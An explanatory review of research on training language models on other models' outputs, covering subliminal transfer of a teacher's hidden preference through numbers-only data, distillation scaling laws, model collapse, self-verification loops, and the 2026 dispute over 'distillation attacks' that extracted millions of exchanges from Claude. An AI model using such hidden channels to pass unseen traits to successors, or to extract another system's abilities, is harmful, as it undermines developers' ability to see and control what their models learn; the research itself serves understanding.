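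van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and extended it to politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, even though each student had the same starting weights as its teacher.

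A short calculation, part of which appears in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), shows why shared weights help. Let θ be the weights of the common starting model and θ + εΔ those of the teacher, where Δ is the direction of the change that created the preference and ε is its small size. If training on the teacher's text changes the student's weights by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

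‖δ − εΔ‖² − ‖εΔ‖² = ‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ).

A small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher whenever δ · Δ is positive. With plain gradient descent, the average first step is approximately δ = ηεFΔ, where η is the learning rate and the matrix F describes how changes in the weights alter the model's predictions on the training text. Then δ · Δ = ηε ΔᵀFΔ, which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher as a whole, including its preference for owls, even though the text contains only numbers. The same direction Δ has no particular meaning in an unrelated student.

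Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the preference corresponds largely to one direction in the model's internal activity. Adding this direction makes the model more likely to mention owls, which any reader could notice, but also shifts its choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. A student with the same internal layout can reproduce those shifts by learning the same direction. Adding directions from OLMo to OLMo itself made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

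Shared weights are not strictly necessary, however. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied architecture and lineage separately. The first four rows below use Pythia models with the same architecture and 160 million parameters. The second column gives the share of training runs in which the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and the third gives the median rise in the animal's probability in those runs.

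| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All five results were well above chance, but a shared architecture alone made very little difference. When teacher and student had different weights and data order, the effect was about as weak as between Pythia and OLMo. Even these small effects may overstate what happens in practice, because the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training the student long enough to damage its language ability.

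The effect can be fragile even between copies of one model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small set of added weights, and that it usually disappeared when they changed the system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model.

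### Why skills can cross between families

A student can predict the teacher's numbers perfectly without acquiring its preference for owls. The preference is a side effect of how one particular network produces those numbers, so it passes easily only to a student that has the same side effect. By contrast, a student trained on worked multiplications such as 23 × 40 = 920 can't reliably predict the results of new ones without learning some way to multiply. The training loss rewards the skill itself, which the student can carry out with different weights or in a recurrent network.

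Shared weights matter much less when the signal openly contains the trait, and another experiment by Tang and colleagues supports this distinction. The student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which include the raised probability of the word "bear". The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and among the small Pythia models, pairs from the same pretrained model had no consistent advantage. In a related test, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer.

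How well a student learns skills still depends on its earlier training, since it must already know enough to follow the text. An older architecture trained from random weights starts with no lineage, but so did the students that Niklaus and colleagues trained on rewritten web pages, and they improved. Such a student could also become more like its teacher by first training on enough of the teacher's text, as some of Li, Zuo and colleagues' mismatched students did, but this does not always work. In *CompassOPD* (2026), a Qwen3 student first trained on solutions from a Qwen3.5 teacher, yet its gains from on-policy distillation soon leveled off, while a student with a Qwen3 teacher kept improving.

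## Whether students can surpass their teachers and gains can compound

A student trained only to imitate one teacher rarely does better than that teacher. Students surpass their teachers when training also draws on something else, such as a check on the answers, a second teacher or text written by people. These additions also largely determine whether gains can build up over several generations of models.

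### How the teacher's loss limits the student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from their teachers' full probabilities, not from generated text. A formula fitted to the results predicts a student's loss on ordinary web text to within about 1%:

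L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ,

g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁).

Here L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss on the same kind of text, N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by training on that many tokens without a teacher. The other symbols are fitted constants. The teacher's size and training data do not appear separately because they affected the student only through L_T.

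As the student grows and trains for longer, the last bracket shrinks towards zero and L_S approaches L_T. The part added to L_T is always positive, so the formula never predicts a student with a lower loss than its teacher. A few real students did have a lower loss than their teachers, but only when their distillation data was limited, perhaps because they had not yet copied all of the teacher's errors.

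A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher's loss L_T falls, the added part g rises, because the student finds a better teacher harder to imitate. In an invented example, the teacher's loss falls from 2.3 to 2.2 to 2.1, while the added part grows from 0.10 to 0.15 to 0.28. The student's loss, which is the sum of the two, falls from 2.40 to 2.35 and then rises to 2.38. Busbridge and colleagues found that the turning point depends on how well the two models can learn, not only on their sizes.

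In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) saw the same reversal in test scores. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on a mixture of real text and a teacher's probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's accuracy by an average of 4.3% over 15 tests, but the same teacher trained on 300 billion tokens raised it by only 2.8%. These are relative gains on a score of about 40%, so the difference is less than one percentage point. They also found that the teacher's loss predicted the student's loss on familiar text well, but not its test scores, so the formula is a better guide to loss than to abilities.

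### Counting the cost of the teacher

Distillation looks cheaper when the teacher is free. Busbridge and colleagues write the full cost as

3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T,

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens, and F(N) is the computation a model of size N needs to process one token, roughly 2N FLOP. The three terms are the cost of training the student, running the teacher on the student's data, and training the teacher.

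Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If its teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens, running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and training it takes 5.9 × 10²¹. The total is about 13 times the compute needed to train the student alone.

When the computation used to train the teacher is counted and there is only one student, ordinary training always gave a lower loss than distillation for the same total computation. Distillation is more efficient when the teacher already exists or will have other uses, and when the student's training uses less computation than a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training matches distillation even if the teacher's training is not counted. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern after pretraining,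 where the benefit of distillation shrank as the amount of data and the size of the student grew.

Someone who trains an old architecture on an existing model's output has an advantage because another developer has already paid to train the teacher. The field as a whole still bears that cost, so distillation is better understood as a way to reuse expensive training than as a substitute for it.

### Four routes past the teacher

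**Selecting correct outputs.** In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-4B acted as its own teacher. It wrote eight solutions per problem, checked them itself and trained on those that passed. Its scores rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2026 (three problems out of 30) and by 6.7 points on HMMT, another mathematics competition. Generating more solutions without careful filtering was not enough. The model had no answer key, so it must have improved because it was somewhat better at judging solutions than at writing them.

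**Combining several sources.** A model can do better than everyone it learned from if their mistakes cancel out. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a transformer on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than any player in the data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. After fine-tuning on sentences from all of them, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

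For any one fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer. If the other 80 spread their errors over 40 possibilities, only about two experts give each wrong answer. A model that always gives its most probable answer will therefore be right, even though most of its training text was wrong. When GPT-2 instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

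The calculation fails if the experts share their mistakes. Language models trained on mostly the same web pages probably share many, so several teachers may offer less protection than they would if their mistakes were independent.

Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that required two facts no single expert knew together. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly. A student can therefore reach conclusions that none of its sources could.

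Real teachers have given smaller gains. In *Beyond the Best Teacher*, Lu, Chen and Tang (2026) used reinforcement learning to make four teachers from one Qwen3-1.7B model, training each new teacher on problems the earlier ones did not solve reliably. They then had the teachers grade the work of a single student of the same size.

| Test | Best single teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of seven tests | 16.37 | 16.70 |
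| LiveCodeBench | 19.23 | 20.83 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 26.67 | 28.50 |

The lead in mathematics is small enough to be due to chance, although a 4-billion-parameter version had a larger lead, 21.97 to 20.55. The result also depended on how the teachers were combined. When all four had equal weight, the student scored only 15.81 in mathematics, below the best teacher. The student also benefited from four reinforcement learning runs, while each teacher had one.

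Well-chosen questions may be enough for a student to surpass a single teacher. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), the developers trained a question writer for a specific student-teacher pair, and the student then scored roughly 35% on LiveCodeBench, compared with its teacher's 33.7%.

A larger student can learn things from real text that its teacher could not. Lu and Liu paired an 8-billion-parameter student with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The teacher averaged 39.9% on the 15 tests, and the student scored 43.5% without its help. Adding the teacher's probabilities improved the student's accuracy by another 0.6% and its perplexity on 11 other kinds of text by 3.4%, but made its perplexity on familiar text 1.9% worse. The best mixture gave the teacher a weight of only 20%. Nearly all of the student's lead over its teacher came from its own size and the real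 text.

After distillation, a developer can train the student further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. The reward does not depend on what the teacher would have done, so the teacher no longer limits the student. Clean measurements of whether students then surpass their teachers are hard to find, because studies tend to compare the student with its own earlier score. Reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score of Lu and colleagues' teacher models from 5.40 to between 15.47 and 16.37. Those models had no teachers of their own, so the result shows how much this training can add but not whether it takes a student past its teacher.

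### How rare cases disappear

If a student model can surpass its teacher, repeating the process might produce further gains. The best-known objection is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually become less accurate representations of the original data. They lose rare cases first, and later their output becomes much less varied.

If one document in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing none about it. A model could learn the exact proportions in the sample and write 1,000 new documents, the next model could learn only from those, and so on. Once the disease is missing from one set, no later model in the chain could write about it.

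| Sets of 1,000 documents | Chance that the disease has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

The share of documents about the disease, averaged across all histories, stays at 0.1% throughout. But in most histories the share falls to zero, and in the few where the disease survives, it becomes too common. A topic that fills half of the documents has practically no risk of disappearing. Real language models can generalize and seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, so they lose rare material less abruptly.

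Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, demonstrated the effect with OPT-125m, a small transformer. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. With no original text after the first generation, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, the damage was minor. They generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which would tend to remove unusual text faster than plain sampling.

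In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that developers usually keep their old data. They trained series of small GPT-2 and Llama 2 models on short children's stories. Loss rose from one generation to the next when each new synthetic dataset replaced the old one, but stayed level or fell when the new text was added to the existing data. Dataset size alone did not explain the difference, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when the old text was replaced with as much purely synthetic text as the growing dataset contained.

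They also worked out the theory for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the first fit contributes one unit of error, the total after n generations grows in proportion to

- 1 + 1 + 1 + … when synthetic data replaces the old data, which gives 100 units after 100 generations;
- 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … when it replaces the old data but each dataset is larger than the last by the same amount, which gives 5.2 units;
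- at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … when it is added to the old data, which gives 1.6 units and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

In the rare disease example, a document in the original set stays there, so later models can always learn from it.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) treat the purely synthetic case as a random walk and prove that the sample size must keep growing to prevent collapse. The second sum above shows that steady growth can be too slow. Doubling the data each time would keep the total below two units, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never reaches 2, but the twenty-first dataset would be about a million times the size of the first.

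*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows, again for simple models, that even a little low-quality synthetic data can stop the error from falling as the dataset grows. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this work, reports that as little as 0.1% can be harmful. This need not contradict the bounded error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, because a bounded error can still stop falling. But the result depends on the synthetic data being wrong in a consistent way, and well-made rephrased text has lowered loss in practice. Niklaus and colleagues argue that their rewritten web pages should not cause collapse because they are mixed with original text and each one starts from a real document instead of a fixed prompt.

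### Repeating the process with a checker

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes, so we can learn little about their practice from results on unfiltered text. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on all of it, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written dataset. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies the harder problem of what happens over many rounds of training when the checker is imperfect and may be biased.

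Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are correct, 10% contain one tempting mistake and 60% contain other mistakes. The checker accepts 90% of the correct answers, 95% of those with the tempting mistake and 20% of the rest. If each new model exactly reproduces the mix of accepted answers, the share of correct ones rises from 30% to 56%, 68% and 71% over three rounds, then falls to 64% by the tenth. By then the checker has removed nearly all of the other mistakes, but it accepts the tempting one slightly more often than the correct answer, and that difference compounds every round. A few rounds of improvement therefore don't guarantee that further rounds will help.

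*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured several rounds of self-training in a real model, Gemma 3 4B. The task was to work out which people in a puzzle always tell the truth and which always lie. The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged them repeatedly. Training then made the solutions it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. For comparison, some rounds used the true answers instead of the model's judgments. The training puzzles were easy, with two or three people, while the test puzzles had up to eight.

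| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with its own judgments | 40.7% |
| Two rounds with its own judgments | 43.3% |
| Three rounds with its own judgments | 44.1% |
| One round with true answers | 46.6% |
| One round with its own judgments, then one with true answers | 53.2% |
| Two rounds with its own judgments, then one with true answers | 52.6% |

Training with the model's own judgments added 9.7 points in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. These are the best results from several settings for the judge's strictness, and with some other settings the third round made the model worse. A single round with true answers beat all three. The training also raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt but hardly changed the chance of solving it within 32 attempts, which suggests that it mainly drew out ability the model already had.

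A better judge narrowed the gap. When the 12-billion-parameter version criticized and revised its own solutions, it reached 52.8%, almost the same as the 53.6% it reached with true answers. The 1-billion-parameter version gained nothing from the same procedure. So the limit may move as models improve, although these puzzles had exact answers. On more open questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's gains were small, such as from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a model that both writes and judges may amplify its own biases. Average scores can hide such damage, so *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimates a model's mastery of separate skills before and after training.

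### What a loop needs from outside

A loop in which each model writes text for the next can contain very different steps.

| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Training on all of a model's own output | Nothing new, and rare material may disappear |
| Rewriting existing documents | A more useful form, plus whatever the teacher already knew |
| Working through a hard problem | Results that the student could not easily compute for itself |
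| Judging its own solutions | Use of any ability to judge that exceeds its ability to solve |
| Learning from a teacher with different training data | Information new to the student, though not to the teacher |
| Checking with an answer key, a proof checker or software tests | An outside standard of what is correct |
| Running an experiment or timing a program | New facts about the world |

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a closed loop of self-imitation cannot improve, and that progress needs a criterion that imitation does not supply. The rules of a game are a sufficient criterion, even if every game is synthetic. The argument is sound for pure imitation but easy to apply too widely. Qi and colleagues' model improved without outside answers because it had abilities it was not yet using. Such gains can last only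 until the model is using those abilities.

The amount of outside information can be small. A proof checker is a short program that can judge any number of attempts, and a model can keep producing useful training text by solving harder problems. However, the supply of problems has to keep up with the model. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, then by the earlier formula ln(1/p), knowing which solutions are correct gives it about 1.2 nats of information per kept solution. At a success rate of 90%, this falls to 0.1. At a success rate of 0.1%, eight attempts will all fail more than 99% of the time, leaving no solutions to keep. The most useful problems lie between these extremes and become harder as the model improves.

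Reinforcement learning could add new abilities to the loop that Bubeck described for GPT-5. GPT-5's teacher, o3, got much of its advantage over GPT-4o from reinforcement learning, so the curriculum could pass on abilities that o3 had gained from scored attempts. GPT-5 could then go through reinforcement learning itself and write better text for its successor. Gains could compound this way as long as developers can find harder problems and reliable ways to score the answers, which is much easier in mathematics and programming than in subjects where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

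## How much of recent models' progress comes from other models' outputs

Developers rarely train two versions of a full-size model, one with text from other models and one without, so the evidence at this scale comes from company statements, outside estimates and comparisons between models that differ in many ways. It suggests that training on other models' outputs is an efficient way to start teaching a model a new ability, and that reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts now produces much of the later improvement. It does not show how much the early training on those outputs contributes to the finished model's performance.

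### The 2026 dispute over distillation

The question became political on February 12, 2026, when OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo that, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on the abilities of OpenAI's models. Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude to improve their own models.

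Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, which focused on programming and using software tools. It attributes over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some of its requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning instead of writing solutions.

The American companies say that model outputs transfer important abilities. Anthropic says that the three developers' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the technique as transferring skills to smaller models "with minimal performance loss". Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that by July, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the US government to act, and officials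 had threatened Chinese companies with sanctions.

Neither Anthropic nor the Forum reports a measured effect on model performance. A count of exchanges shows how much effort a developer made, not how much its model improved. Anthropic reports that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently expected the newer model to be a better teacher, although in controlled experiments the strongest model has often not been the best teacher.

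The claim that loss is minimal is too general. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that smaller students lose more, as happened with the Qwen models trained on R1's samples.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion, so Lambert thinks this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible.

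By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the roughly 4 billion in R1's 800,000 samples, which sharply raised the scores of several open models. The small number of exchanges is therefore weak evidence that their effect was small. A better reason to think so is that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, which left less unused ability for Claude's solutions to bring out.

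### A start for reinforcement learning

Lambert concluded in February that Claude's outputs were useful but not a crucial factor in these developers' post-training. In August, he added in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers mainly use outputs to introduce new behavior during fine-tuning or late pretraining. He expects them to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as the research physics problems on which American models are far ahead. The developer can collect some problems, have a frontier model solve them and fine-tune on the solutions. It must still generate and filter more data afterward and run extensive reinforcement learning.

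Other models' outputs are harder to use in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained has to generate its own attempts, and doing so takes most of the computation. Lambert argues that as developers do more reinforcement learning, other models' outputs account for a smaller share of final performance.

But a small share of the gain can still be important. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, gives training settings that show why. The model first attempts each problem 16 times, and the program drops the problem unless between 5% and 80% of the attempts succeed. The program then collects 128 attempts at each remaining problem and trains the model on them only if between 10% and 80% succeed.

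Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time. Its chance of passing the first filter is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, and it has practically no chance of passing the second, which requires 13 successes. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to 30%, it will pass both filters almost every time. The fine-tuning might use little computation and add few points by itself, but it would determine whether reinforcement learning could use those problems.

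Beren Millidge, writing in June 2026, accepts that other models' outputs give a model a good start, but argues that developers could get one in other ways. A model can make many attempts and fine-tune on its own successes. At a success rate of 1%, each correct solution takes 100 attempts on average, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. Developers can also pay experts to write out their reasoning, which he says American companies do on a large scale. He suspects that Chinese developers use models instead because they are much cheaper, which is also why his own company, Zyphra, does so. He thinks the harder problems are building varied tasks that a model cannot cheat on and checking the answers reliably.

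Millidge cites R1-Zero as a model that learned to reason without a teacher model's solutions, but its pretraining data already contained answers from OpenAI's models. His other example, Microsoft's model, is a better test of whether a model can learn to reason without a teacher.

Millidge's argument is mainly about what would happen if Chinese developers lost access to American models, which is a different question from how much those models' outputs have contributed. The outputs could have contributed a lot and still be replaceable. He suspects that Western developers also pretrain on text from their own earlier models.

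Lambert similarly distinguishes synthetic data in general from the outputs of Claude or GPT. He calls synthetic data arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day, but developers can generate it with open models or their own. A Chinese developer's progress could therefore depend heavily on model-written text but little on Claude's outputs.

### How much computation outputs could save

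Epoch AI asks how companies with about a tenth of the leading developers' compute could keep up. These companies could invent better methods, copy others' methods, or train on stronger models' outputs. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller companies more than their larger rivals.

Epoch AI doubts that companies with less computation can catch up by inventing better methods, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computation and the richest companies can pay for the best researchers. Companies clearly copy each other, and several released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But large companies copy small ones too, particularly when the small ones publish their models. Training on another model's outputs favors the follower most, and Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can reduce the computation needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. With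 a threefold saving, a company with a tenth of its rival's computation would still have an effective disadvantage of about 3.3-fold.

The estimate rests on three comparisons.

- R1's students reached a given score on GPQA Diamond with several times less pretraining computation than ordinary models, and a given score on MATH with orders of magnitude less.
- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers made other improvements as well, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on the contribution of distillation.
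- OpenAI's small models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

The first comparison leaves out the long answers written by models trained on R1's outputs, which take more computation per question. The large difference between the two tests also suggests that part of the gain was narrow. The third comparison depends on human preferences, which were a poor guide in 2023, when raters liked models trained to imitate ChatGPT far more than their test scores justified. Epoch AI notes that the small OpenAI models do considerably worse on some benchmarks and often struggle to recall facts. A several-fold saving is therefore plausible for a follower, but these comparisons don't establish it.

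The estimate is also of little use for judging progress at the frontier, because the leading developer has no stronger outside model to learn from. It can use its own earlier models, as OpenAI did with o3, but it has already paid to train those.

### A strong model without an outside teacher

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is the best example showing that developers don't need a rival's outputs. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI says in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) that it did not distill from any other developer's model, on the principle that abilities should be "learned, not inherited".

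The technical report supports this for pretraining. Microsoft AI pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens of text and code, then on 3.55 trillion more selected from the same material. It added no model-written text and tried to remove any already there by scoring web pages with a detector and excluding sites that contained a lot of it. Other developers' models did help choose the data. A small Qwen model identified near-duplicates, and a larger one judged the quality of web pages about programming. Language models used to extract text from web pages could keep or delete passages but not write new ones.

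Later training used much synthetic data. Microsoft generated more than 150 simulated software environments with 130,000 tasks, along with programming problems and instructions to follow. The model practiced on these rather than imitating ready-made solutions. It also learned from its own solutions, since reinforcement learning runs produced many reasoning traces that could be used for fine-tuning. Microsoft found that fine-tuning on about a million of these traces was enough to match the model that wrote them. The company also used such traces to recover from failed runs and to pass reasoning ability on to newer base models. Finally, Microsoft trained three specialist models, in science and mathematics, programming, and general helpfulness, and fine-tuned a single model on their outputs.

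MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a developer can train a model without an outside teacher, but Microsoft still used synthetic data. It trained new base models on traces from earlier models, which is good evidence that text can carry reasoning ability from one generation to the next.

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 99.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs, it scored 52.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%. It was further behind on GPQA Diamond, with 84.2% to Opus 4.6's 91.3%, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, with 46.0% to 65.4%. Microsoft had not trained it specifically on command-line tasks. In blind comparisons, raters preferred its answers 43% of the time and those of Opus 4.6 52% of the time.

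Three Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 (58.6%), GLM-5.1 (58.4%) and DeepSeek V4 (55.4%), also did better on SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of training on Claude's outputs. Those outputs might explain part of the lead, but so might differences in model size or training. Test conditions may also have differed, because Microsoft took the other models' scores from their developers.

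Microsoft also compared base models before any reinforcement learning, using bits per byte, a form of loss (lower is better) that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. On four private test sets, its base model did better than those of DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Gemma 4 31B, but worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. On the mathematics set, it scored 0.3844, compared with 0.3853 for Kimi K2 and 0.3788 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Pretraining without synthetic text can therefore produce a competitive base model. The measure may favor Microsoft somewhat, though, because training on model-written text can raise a model's loss on human text even while its abilities improve, as Kim and Rush found in translation.

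Millidge doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its data, since traces are now all over the internet. If just 0.01% of the 30 trillion tokens were traces from other models, that would be 3 billion tokens, nearly as many as in R1's 800,000 samples. Traces scattered through pretraining probably have less effect than the same number in a final stage of fine-tuning, but they could still teach the model some reasoning that reinforcement learning then strengthens. Microsoft's model is therefore strong evidence that a developer doesn't need to collect a rival's outputs on purpose, but weaker evidence that reasoning would have appeared in a model never trained on them.

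### A model that started from Kimi's text

Inkling, Thinking Machines' first released model, is similar in size but started its post-training differently. It has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion for each token, and trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The company confirms that it first fine-tuned Inkling on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5". This stage used a small fraction of the computation, and most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts.

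These are the scores that the two developers report on tests they have in common:

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 77.6 | 76.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | 54.3 | 50.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 69 | 79.8 | 70.2 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 31 | 43.9 | 36.9 |

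Inkling did better than MAI-Thinking-1 on all six tests, but the results do not suggest that Kimi K2.5 is the reason. The two largest gaps were in factual recall and instruction following. Factual recall depends mostly on pretraining, and Inkling also beat Kimi K2.5 on it by 7 points. For instruction following, Thinking Machines ran reinforcement learning with its own graders.

Thinking Machines' smaller model is another reason to be careful with gaps of a few points. Inkling-Small uses 12 billion parameters per token and had the same kind of post-training as Inkling, but the company improved its pretraining data and recipe. It scored 88.3% on GPQA Diamond, slightly more than Inkling, but did much worse on SimpleQA Verified. Changes in pretraining can evidently produce differences as large as those between Inkling and MAI-Thinking-1 on the mathematics, science and programming tests.

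On five of the six tests, Inkling also outscored the only teacher its developer names. This fits Lambert's and Millidge's view that a teacher's text gives a model a start and later training takes it further. But Inkling also had other teachers and its own very large pretraining run, so this isn't a clean case of a student surpassing its teacher.

Inkling is evidence against Microsoft AI's claim that abilities gained by imitation are not robust enough for long reinforcement learning runs. The model began with imitation, and Thinking Machines reports that its reasoning scores rose steadily through two long runs. Its short period of imitation did not prevent further progress, although a longer one might.

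Both models were well behind the best closed ones, whether or not their training began with another model's outputs. In Thinking Machines' comparison, for example, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro.

### What the open-weight lag measures

People often judge the effect of distillation by how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates this lag from a combined index of benchmark scores. For each open-weight model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counts how many days earlier it was released.

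Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4, 2026. On December 3, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed since its release. The best American open-weight model on that date, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag depends on how far behind a model is and how fast the frontier is moving. A model that is 30 points behind the best closed score has a lag of three months if that score rises by 10 points a month, but only six weeks if it rises by 20. The lag also depends on when companies release their models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap could be longer or shorter than the public one.

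A short lag can even be evidence against copying, because a developer needs time to collect a new model's outputs, train on them, run reinforcement learning and test the result. Lambert therefore thinks that Claude Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. An open model may have been trained on the outputs of an older model it has already passed, since the closed model it now matches may have come out too late.

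Most importantly, Moonshot's 93-day lag does not show how far behind it would have been without other models' outputs. If it would have been 150 days behind, the outputs saved it 57 days. If it would have been 95 days behind, they saved it only two.

A developer could measure how much other models' outputs contributed by repeating its post-training without them. Thinking Machines, for example, could run the same reinforcement learning on Inkling's base model with and without the initial fine-tuning. Although the initial fine-tuning took little compute, the comparison would take a lot because it requires a second run of reinforcement learning.
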